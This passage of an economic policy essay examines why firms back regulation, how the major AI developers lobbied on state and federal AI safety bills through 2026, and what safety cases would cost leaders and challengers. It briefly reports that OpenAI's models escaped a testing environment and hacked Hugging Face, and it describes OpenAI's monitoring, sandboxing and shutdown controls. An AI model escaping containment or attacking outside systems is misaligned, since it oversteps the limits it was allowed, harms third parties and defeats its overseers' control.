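The count is not a good estimate of how often large firms ask for stricter rules in general. The House bill followed a draft by a coalition that included some of the companies it would regulate, and it offered many firms free permits. The count also includes firms of every size and doesn't separate firms that were hedging from firms that wanted a tougher bill. Estimating the general rate would require a broad sample of proposed rules and a record of whether each large firm asked for something stricter or weaker than the government had proposed. Perlman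 and Kennard set out to explain why firms support rules, and their results don't provide that rate.

Such a count would also miss firms that want a rule but don't say so. Drahos found that oil and gas companies hesitated to break with their trade associations, where they needed influence on other issues, so some opposed rules they privately favored. In Kennard's model, supporters also go quiet when politicians are hostile to regulation, while opponents keep spending to make sure nothing passes. A survey taken in such a period would make industry look more united against regulation than it really was.

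Researchers also cannot estimate how often large firms ask for costly rules from how often those rules benefit them. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, estimated the costs of all significant American regulations from 1970 to 2018 and found that rising costs reduced sales and profitability at small firms and increased them at large firms. If large firms always asked for rules that profited them, they would constantly demand more regulation.

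### A neutral regulator can still favor large firms

A regulator may treat large firms better for its own reasons. Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote the demanding test for capture with David Moss, showed this with a model of drug approval in *Protection without Capture* (2004). In the model, older and larger companies still get faster decisions from an agency over which no firm has any special influence, for two main reasons.

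Established drug companies benefit from being familiar to the regulator. An agency that approves a dangerous drug damages its reputation, and a later recall won't repair it. So the agency keeps studying a drug until its estimate of the danger is low enough that learning more isn't worth the wait. It has less to learn when it already knows the company well. In Carpenter's model, once a company has four approved drugs, the variance in the agency's estimate of how safe the company's products tend to be is a fifth of what it would be for a newcomer. A familiar company can win approval sooner than an unknown one even if its safety record is slightly worse than average.

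The second reason is that patients press hardest for the first treatment. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease, and two drugs can each cure 60% of them. The first drug can cure 60,000. The second can then cure 24,000 of the remaining 40,000, so the agency gains less by approving it quickly. Large companies tend to reach new diseases first, so they benefit more often. A second drug that is much better than the first may still get a faster decision.

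Delay also hurts small companies more, even if every company waits equally long. An established firm can rely on income from its other products, while a startup with one drug may run out of money.

Carpenter suggested ways to distinguish this process from capture. If the agency is learning, a large firm's advantage should shrink or disappear among firms that have submitted the same number of drugs. The advantage of being first should depend on how well patients, rather than producers, are organized. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested these ideas in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, using 766 drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, including some that the agency had not approved. Familiarity and early entry accounted for as much as 70% of the large firms' advantage, and familiarity alone for 30% to 55%. Measures of political influence,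 such as lobbying budgets, had no consistent effect.

These results weaken the common argument that if large firms do well under a rule, they must have arranged it. But they don't rule out capture of the FDA. Lobbying budgets are a crude measure of influence, and Carpenter and colleagues had company data for only 538 drugs. The advantage of early entry is also ambiguous evidence, since *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* shows that capture can produce the same advantage.

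### Observations that separate the motives

A firm may support a stricter rule to keep competitors out, to know which rules it will face, to soften a rule it expects anyway, or because it believes the rule is needed. All four motives can produce the same public statement, so the useful evidence comes from situations in which those motives would lead the firm to act differently.

| Situation | Wants a barrier | Wants certainty | Expects the rule anyway | Believes the rule is needed |
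|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals find a cheaper way to be equally safe | Opposes allowing it | Accepts it if the rule stays stable | Accepts it, and may use it too | Welcomes it |
| The threat of regulation fades | Keeps asking if it can still win | Keeps asking if rules still vary or may change | Drops its support | Keeps asking |
| A proposed change would cost the firm more than its rivals | Opposes it | May accept it if it will last | Seeks a milder version | Accepts it if it prevents enough harm |
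| Lawmakers offer a mild, permanent national rule | Wants it stricter if small rivals can meet it | Welcomes it | Welcomes it | Objects if it leaves serious risks |
| New evidence shows that the danger is smaller | Defends the rule | Resists any change | Asks for relief | Accepts a looser rule |
| The firm lobbies in private | Asks for details that burden rivals | Asks for fixed terms and dates | Asks for exemptions and delays | Asks for what it asks for in public |

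The two rows about cheaper compliance and smaller danger are probably the most useful for detecting a firm that wants a barrier. In both cases, the public could have the same safety for less money, and the firm's only reason to object is its competitive position. A firm that wants certainty might also object, but it should stop if the government promises to keep the new rule unchanged for long enough.

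A firm's statements about a hypothetical rule are weak evidence of what it wants because, as Vormedal and Meckling point out, a company can propose a policy it knows will fail in order to stall one that is more likely to pass. Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to fake. For example, the utilities Exelon and Pacific Gas & Electric left the US Chamber of Commerce to protest its opposition to greenhouse gas regulation, and Pacific Gas & Electric spent more than $27 million on lobbying in 2008.

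These actions are good evidence that both companies wanted the climate legislation, but they don't show why. Exelon generated over 90% of its electricity from nuclear power and expected emissions trading to bring it a net gain equal to 36% of its operating income. It would have had reason to leave the Chamber whether or not its executives worried about the climate.

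## What the leading AI companies have supported and opposed

Until 2026, most of the largest AI developers resisted binding safety rules whenever a legislature came close to adopting them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, backed more rules than its competitors did. OpenAI and Google became more supportive of regulation in 2026, but both oppose the strictest bill now before a state legislature.

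| Bill | Outcome | Main duties | Change in the making | Large developers' positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, outside audits | Legislators dropped a new agency and limited lawsuits | OpenAI, Google and Meta objected; Anthropic gave guarded support |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Legislators added outside audits, then removed them | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI resisted it and endorsed it later |
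| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports | Outside audits and whistleblower protection came out | Trade groups for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft opposed it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, 2026 | Similar to SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit | The audit stayed in | Anthropic backed it; OpenAI wants other states to copy it |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | In negotiation, December 2026 | Risk reports, yearly audits, outside evaluations every 120 days | The Senate made it much stricter in July 2026 | Anthropic supports it; OpenAI and Google oppose it |

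### Licensing in Washington, lobbying in Brussels

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the license of a developer that broke its safety standards. OpenAI led the market at the time, and licensing is one of the strongest regulatory barriers to entry.

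In 2022 OpenAI asked for milder rules in Europe. The European Union's draft AI Act imposed strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and some officials wanted to put general-purpose models in that category. Documents that Time magazine published in June 2023 show that OpenAI argued against this. It told officials that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left general-purpose models out of the category. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's efforts mattered.

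The two positions can be reconciled, since Altman wanted licenses for systems more powerful than GPT-3. Still, OpenAI asked for a strict rule in Washington, where Congress had no bill to vote on, and for a looser one in Brussels, where legislators were writing the text. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to make developers get government approval before releasing a model. OpenAI had far more competition by then, so if it had wanted licensing as a barrier to entry, it would have had more reason to ask for it.

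The European lobbying does not look like an attempt by leading companies to burden challengers either. Two smaller developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, persuaded their governments to resist the part of the act that the large American companies also disliked. After the act passed, the EU drew up a voluntary code of practice for complying with it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

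### SB 1047 and the veto

In 2024 California came close to adopting a much more demanding law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and at least $100 million to train, as well as some expensive adaptations of large models. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, be able to shut a model down completely and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even staunch supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

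Google registered its position on the bill as "oppose unless amended", and Meta registered concerns. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Musk endorsed it, although xAI was then trying to catch up with the leaders and would have had to comply. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, said it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency and limit the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of these changes in August 2024. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this.

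The established companies were the main opponents of SB 1047, and the two developers that came closest to supporting it were both younger and smaller. We would expect the reverse if the bill had been a way to shut out challengers. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

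Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his own account of these events in a December 2026 post, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reprinted in translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He wrote that the large companies hated SB 1047 far more than most legislation, and that Newsom was almost certain to veto it unless at least one of them stayed neutral. Amodei spent weeks on possible compromises and tried to soften the industry's opposition. He thought he had nearly succeeded, but the companies decided even the amended bill was too strict.

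Amodei was answering critics who accused Anthropic of weakening safety bills, so he had reason to present its role favorably, but Anthropic's letters from 2024 support the outline of his account. If he is also right that no bill could pass without a large developer's consent, the industry had great influence over state law and used it to make the rules looser.

### Two disclosure laws

After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, which recommended more transparency. Wiener then wrote a lighter bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and they may not retaliate against employees who report safety concerns. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement.

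According to CSIS, legislators amended the bill in July 2025 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, then removed the requirement before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used one. Legislators also dropped a clause that would have required the attorney general to propose a way to manage the risks from smaller developers if they proved dangerous.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8 but said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. AINews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reports that two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress, opposed the bill. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. After the bill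 passed the legislature, Meta called it a step in the right direction. Amodei says that Anthropic had earlier drafted a stronger proposal, and that the bill's authors had to weaken it until at least one other large company would stay neutral.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. CSIS found only three models above that computing threshold in public estimates from May 2026, all made by xAI or OpenAI. The real number is probably higher, because developers often keep their training figures secret. Anthropic expected the law to cover it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the company was the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, about two weeks before the law took effect on January 1, 2026.

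New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also met industry opposition. An early version required outside audits, protected whistleblowers, and covered cheap models trained on the output of more powerful ones. That provision was probably a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released such a model in January 2025. Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed the bill. Anthropic took no official position, but its cofounder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk. One of the sponsors replied that he had designed it not to apply to smaller companies.

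The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, all three provisions were gone, and the law covered the same developers as SB 53. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's.

CSIS concluded that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while those that became law resembled what leading developers already did. Publishing a safety framework takes little extra work for a company that already writes one, which helps explain why large developers came to accept these laws. For the same reason, the laws are a poor test of whether those developers would accept a rule that changed their behavior.

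While the states were debating these bills, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it in the summer of 2025. OpenAI, Google and Meta supported some form of federal preemption that year, while Anthropic opposed it.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 kept the outside audit requirement that California and New York had removed. Once a year, a developer must hire a third party to check whether it has followed its own safety framework and made the disclosures the law requires. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good.

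Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in getting the law passed, and he called it the strongest in the country. In Illinois, OpenAI had also backed a separate bill, SB 3444, which would have given developers legal protection if their systems caused large-scale harm. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that Anthropic lobbied against that bill.

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised SB 315 as the third step toward a common standard. He said California had established disclosure, New York had shown that another state could adopt it, and Illinois had added independent verification. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass nearly the same law until the laws amount to a national standard that Congress could adopt. Gizmodo, summarizing a Politico report, wrote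 that OpenAI pursued the plan by lobbying state by state, and noted that the company had by then endorsed SB 53.

Lehane warned that a patchwork of different laws would use up developers' resources, "especially at start-ups and small companies". That is a weak argument against differences between California's and New York's laws, which apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so very few start-ups would have to follow either. The argument is better for large developers, which might have to give several states different reports on the same model.

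Anthropic was pursuing nearly the opposite strategy, using each law as the starting point for a stricter one. Amodei says the passage of SB 53 let the company promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the company had supported the recent state disclosure laws, but that AI was advancing too quickly for transparency alone to be enough.

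### The Massachusetts bill

The two strategies conflicted in Massachusetts. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 2630* (2025), which a legislative committee approved in October 2025, was among the least strict bills that CSIS examined. Like SB 53, it required developers only to disclose whether they had used outside evaluators. In July 2026 the Senate put the bill's AI provisions into a large economic development bill and made them much stricter.

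The new duties come from an amendment, Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), and there are three of them:

- *Risk reports.* At least every 180 days, a large developer must publish an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models, including any it uses internally that are much more capable than those it has released.
- *Audits.* Once a year, an outside auditor must check whether the developer has complied with most of the law's other requirements, much as in Illinois.
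- *Evaluations.* At least every 120 days, outside experts must assess the danger from the models themselves. They get access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and they publish their own report, which says whether they disagree with the developer's.

The risk report resembles a safety case, although the amendment does not use that term. It must give enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. A safety case would also include an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Massachusetts bill sets no acceptable level of risk, and the state could not use an evaluator's findings to stop a developer's work.

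To keep the evaluators independent, the amendment also bars them from depending financially on the developer and bars the developer from making their fee conditional on the result. The attorney general would set qualifications for evaluators and could publish ratings of their work. In the Senate-passed version published by the Massachusetts Legislature, a developer that fails to publish a required document or breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. The attorney general could also amend the regulations that implement the law, so some of its requirements could change.

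Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). OpenAI asked the state to follow Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. OpenAI also argued that the evaluations would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks.

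Fowler's comparison is fair about the extra work, but an inspection is not much use if it doesn't check the part that is dangerous. The objection about delay is harder to judge. The amendment requires evaluations at fixed intervals but does not require a developer to wait for one before releasing a model. An evaluation could still delay a release by taking up the time of the staff preparing it.

Google opposes the Massachusetts provisions too, while safety groups support them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The House passed its version of the economic development bill 148 to 2, without the AI provisions. A committee from both chambers has been negotiating since July 30. The bill will die if the chambers do not agree by January 5, 2027, according to Mendelsohn (2026), *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent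 AI evals*.

### The summer of 2026

By the time the Massachusetts Senate voted, the federal government had begun to restrict AI models without any new law. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model, which could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered requiring government review before companies released such models. Instead, President Trump's executive order of June 2 asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for a 30-day review.

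Ten days later the government imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which blocked access for people who were not US citizens. Later in June it pressed OpenAI to limit its latest model to about 20 government-approved partners. According to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), which draws on a Politico report of June 26, executives considered these improvised restrictions more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and one called them "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, said the industry was preparing a coordinated push for a formal framework. Some companies feared that the White House would retaliate if they pressed it too hard.

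OpenAI now had something like the licensing Altman had asked for in 2023, but without published standards or deadlines. A company in that position has good reason to want a written rule, even a fairly strict one.

By the middle of July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published proposals for regulating frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares them. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and all three wanted the United States to set the terms. They disagreed about who should have the final word:

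- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a dangerous model from the start.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it and the government would supervise it. Reviews would be voluntary at first and might become mandatory later.
- Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries in roughly the way that inspectors monitor nuclear programs.

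The dates only partly support the idea that the government's restrictions changed the companies' minds. OpenAI published a federal plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), on June 3, nine days before the export controls. Amodei called for binding regulation on June 10, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The same day, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests and not to block state laws without a rigorous federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Altman's proposal for an international forum, Hassabis's proposal and the trade group's campaign all came after the export controls.

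However, the White House has been interested in reviewing models since April, so by early June OpenAI and Anthropic could already have expected intervention. Amodei says nobody pressed Anthropic to move beyond transparency. He also asked for an agency that could block Anthropic's own releases, which is more than a company would need to propose if it wanted only predictable treatment.

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all called for outside testing by mid-July, but by early September only Anthropic supported it in the Massachusetts bill. OpenAI and Google may sincerely believe that testing belongs with the federal government, which has classified information and technical staff that a state lacks. Lehane made that argument in July, before the Massachusetts Senate voted. But a company that wants to appear responsible without accepting new duties would take the same position,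 because the state law might pass and a federal law might never pass.

OpenAI has backed some state bills that require more than disclosure. On September 9 it endorsed four bills that were awaiting Newsom's decision, including SB 813, which Forkast describes as requiring independent risk assessments. OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which gave the company another reason to favor regulation then. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that in October safety advocates attacked a federal bill Anthropic had drafted.

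### Political money

AI companies and their executives also spend money on elections. The largest fund, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wants a single national framework instead of a patchwork of state rules. Meta set up two funds, one of them for California, and said it would put tens of millions of dollars into each.

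In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Amodei later described this kind of spending as part of a mostly defensive effort against the campaign to preempt state laws. Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, found that some of the company's staff had also donated to candidates and committees in the state while its legislators were considering the AI bill. These gifts are tiny compared with the national funds, and they do not necessarily reflect company policy.

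Leading the Future gives to both parties. It backed five House Democrats in one week in April 2026 (Chalfant, 2026, in *Debatable*). The fund works to keep strict safety rules from passing, so a donor who wanted to burden smaller rivals with such rules would have little reason to support it. Brockman's donations were his own, though, and they don't always match OpenAI's public position. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Eight months later, OpenAI was citing that law as a model for other states.

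## What a safety case would cost and which AI developers would bear it

AI developers would have to do more to produce safety cases than to publish the safety frameworks that American states now require. A framework is a company-wide plan, while a safety case covers one system and, as Buhl and colleagues point out, must also justify the framework. A developer would have to show that its model stayed below the danger thresholds it set for itself and explain why a model below those thresholds is safe to release.

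How much a safety case requirement would keep competitors out depends on which costs are fixed regardless of company size and which grow with a company's business.

### The parts of the cost

Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to add two kinds of cost. Documentation costs come from keeping records and arranging them into an argument, and templates and shared industry standards can reduce them. Risk management costs come from the tests and safeguards that the argument relies on, and these should add little for developers that already manage their risks well. The same duty might therefore require little more than paperwork from a leading developer with a mature safety program, while a developer that is behind would also have to build the program.

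| Part of the cost | How it varies | What OpenAI has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Mostly fixed for each model | No figure in its August 2026 account |
| Safeguards, including monitoring | Design is fixed for each company; running costs rise with use | Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers |
| Security | Mostly fixed for each company, and higher for more capable models | "Great cost", with no total |
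| Writing the argument | Fixed for each model, and highest for the first | No figure in its August 2026 account |
| Independent review | Fixed for each model or each review period | No figure in its August 2026 account |
| Delay | Rises with the sales that a new model would bring | Two weeks for some training in August, with no dollar figure |

Estimates of what it costs to comply with the European Union's AI Act are little help in pricing a frontier safety case. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites two, one of up to €400,000 and the other of up to 17% of development costs. The two limits match only for a system that costs about €2.4 million to develop. For a $1 billion model, the first would be about 0.05% of development costs, and the second would be $170 million. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% figure to a study from 2021, when the act was still a draft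 aimed at particular uses of AI.

### What OpenAI requires of itself

OpenAI has begun to impose something like a safety-case duty on itself. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes models harder to assess.

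OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Outsiders also test the most capable models before release, but the company's own committees supervise the decisions. OpenAI can change these rules if they become too expensive, but it could not change a legal duty.

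The best cost figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026 after the company's models hacked Hugging Face. The paper describes a monitoring system in which simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computing to examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimated that the system uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, though the figure varies a lot by task.

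eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a fifth of a computing cluster and predicted that it would raise the barrier to entry. That overstates the cost, because the 20% applies only to the monitored work. If a third of a company's computing needs monitoring, its computing bill rises by less than 7%. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to nearly all uses of its frontier models, so its own share is probably higher. The surcharge does increase the money an entrant has to raise, since computing is most of what AI companies spend, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). But a challenger pays roughly the same percentage as a leader.

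Security is less favorable to small companies. OpenAI now cuts its training systems off from the internet, isolates the programs that its models write, and runs a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. Much of this engineering would cost about as much for a small cluster as for a large one. OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models to look for holes in these barriers. A challenger would have to do this testing with less capable models, although the models it needed to contain would also be less capable.

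Delay may be the largest cost. Experts told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). If all of that growth came from new models, releasing every model two weeks later would cost OpenAI about $150 million in revenue each quarter, ten times the higher estimate for the investigation. The true figure may be much smaller, because some of the growth would have come from existing models.

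OpenAI said it would not bill customers for its new AI safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company that covers such a cost itself earns less, unless it wins customers from rivals.

### A leader and a challenger

The cost of training a frontier model has risen so fast that a large compliance bill can look small beside it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives Epoch AI's estimates of $2.1 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. It also quotes Dario Amodei's prediction that frontier models trained in 2024 would cost about $1 billion and the next generation perhaps $10 billion. OpenAI's spending makes these predictions plausible. In the second quarter of 2026, it had $6.7 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, so it spent about $19 billion in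 total, including training.

The example below compares a leading AI developer with a challenger that has just grown large enough to need safety cases. The 20% figure for monitoring comes from OpenAI. The other numbers are assumptions, including that the leader spends $5 billion a year on monitored computing and the challenger spends $100 million.

| Yearly cost of the duty | Leader | Challenger |
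|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30 billion | $600 million |
| Security and permanent safety staff | $30 million | $30 million |
| Tests, argument and review for two models | $20 million | $20 million |
| Monitoring | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Total | $1.05 billion | $70 million |
| Total as a share of revenue | 3.5% | 11.7% |

The leader pays fifteen times as much as the challenger, but the challenger spends more than three times as large a share of its revenue. Nearly all of the difference in share comes from the $50 million that both must pay regardless of size. If that fixed cost were $5 million, it would take less than 1% of the challenger's revenue. At $500 million it would take 83%, and the challenger would probably leave the market or sell itself to a larger company.

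Whether $50 million is a serious barrier also depends on how much the challenger spends on training. A $50 million safety case adds 5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, and investors who will pay for the run will probably pay for the safety case too. But it doubles the cost for a company that has found a way to train a competitive model for $50 million. A fixed cost therefore does the most harm to challengers that compete by being cheap, which are also the most likely to bring prices down.

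The leader may profit from the duty if it already does most of what the duty requires. Suppose the challenger closes, and the leader keeps 40 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit. If the leader was already monitoring its models, the duty costs it $50 million, which it recovers by winning about a fifth of the challenger's customers. If the leader has to start monitoring, the duty costs it $1.05 billion, and winning all of the challenger's customers would add only $240 million in profit. The leader could make up the rest by raising prices nearly 3%, but not if customers could switch to other suppliers.

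The leader may not be the only company with safeguards in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in 2025. Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42 were among them, though none of these four is a leading developer. Having a policy costs much less than carrying it out, but these companies would already have a policy to build on.

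### Revenue and computing thresholds

A start-up below the threshold pays none of these costs directly. If a safety-case duty copied California's thresholds of $500 million in yearly revenue and 10²⁶ training operations, a start-up could build its first models and find customers before it needed a safety case.

Under the assumptions above, a company whose revenue passed $500 million would immediately go from paying nothing to paying about 13% of its revenue. It might delay a product or sell itself to a company that already had a safety team. A legislature could make the increase more gradual by phasing in requirements as revenue grew to, say, $2 billion, when the $50 million of fixed costs would be only 2.5% of revenue.

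The threshold is also very low compared with the leaders' revenue. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $500 million about every four days. A threshold of $5 billion would still cover Anthropic and OpenAI, and would exempt challengers, for whom the duty is a heavier burden. But an exempt challenger could release a dangerous model without a safety case. Buhl and colleagues thought the developers covered could probably afford safety cases, because frontier development is so expensive that only well-funded companies attempt it. That argument is more convincing for a company with $5 billion in revenue than for one with $500 million.

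A computing threshold with no revenue test would cover more companies every year. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost less than $20 million in five years. A company that spent that much would then owe the same safety case as the leaders, even though its model would probably be far behind the frontier. The leaders would be covered from the start, so a fixed threshold would become a growing barrier to everyone else.

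Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computing and stay below the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised against relying on training computation alone for this sort of reason, but said it might still be the most attractive measure of its type because dataset size and spending are hard to compare between developers. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would follow the risk more closely. But a company would have to test its models for them to find out whether the duty applied, so even start-ups would pay for that part of a safety case.

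Any fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* predicts that firms will avoid as much of the AI Act as they can while technically complying with it. Under a revenue threshold, for example, a developer might put its model in a separate company with little revenue, unless the law counted the whole group's revenue.

### Downloadable models

For developers that let anyone download a model and run it on their own computer, the main problem is finding safety arguments they can truthfully make. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, users reach the model through the developer's servers, and an AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts the staff. A developer can also block a user or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy. The developer may not know what people do with the model,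 and the California report notes that this makes it hard to regulate open models by their effects.

A downloadable model can still have a good safety case if it is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, a term they take from earlier work by Clymer and others. The argument must allow for improvements that users make later. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of expected progress in prompting the model and connecting it to tools, and for some further training. Beyond that, the developer must prepare a new safety case. This deadline works for a hosted model but comes too late to change anything for a downloadable one, so the first safety case for a downloadable model has to cover as long as anyone might use it.

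A downloadable model below the danger line might need a cheaper safety case than a hosted one, because its developer does not have to pay to monitor public use. Above the line, the developer might be unable to make a safety case at any price. It could offer the model on its own servers first and allow downloads later, once defenses had improved or testing had shown that the model was less dangerous than it seemed. Unless that happened, the duty would amount to a ban on releasing the most capable models for download.

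Such a ban could help the leading developers more than any of the compliance costs above, since a free model of similar quality limits what they can charge. It could also be justified, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. One sign that the ban went too far would be the regulator rejecting a downloadable model that is no more dangerous than a hosted one it has already approved.

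### Foreign developers

A foreign developer has to comply only where it does business and the local government can punish it. The AI Act's heaviest fines, €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, are a strong threat to a company with European customers but little threat to one with no customers or property in Europe, even if Europeans download its models.

For companies that sell in several countries, the second safety case should cost less than the first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its Californian and European duties in one document. A foreign challenger could do the same if governments accepted similar evidence. Otherwise, it would have to repeat some of the tests and reviews, and a company with few sales in a country might not offer its model there.

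Foreign developers that the law doesn't cover can also take away the leaders' reason to want it. In Kennard's model of the climate bill, domestic firms gained much less from a costly rule when some of their competitors were abroad. If Americans could switch to a foreign AI model whose developer had never written a safety case, the leaders could not raise their prices to cover the cost of their own safety cases. An American leader that wanted the duty as a barrier to entry would therefore also want the government to stop American companies from hosting foreign models without safety cases. A company worried about safety would have reason to ask for this too.

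### Which kinds of tightening hurt challengers

Lowering the accepted risk would affect the leading developers first. Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses a limit of one in ten million per year, and experience alone could not prove that a model stays below it. To be 95% confident, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe, or 300 million years if the government made the limit ten times stricter. The developer has to rely on an argument instead, and the argument is easiest to make for a model that cannot do much harm.

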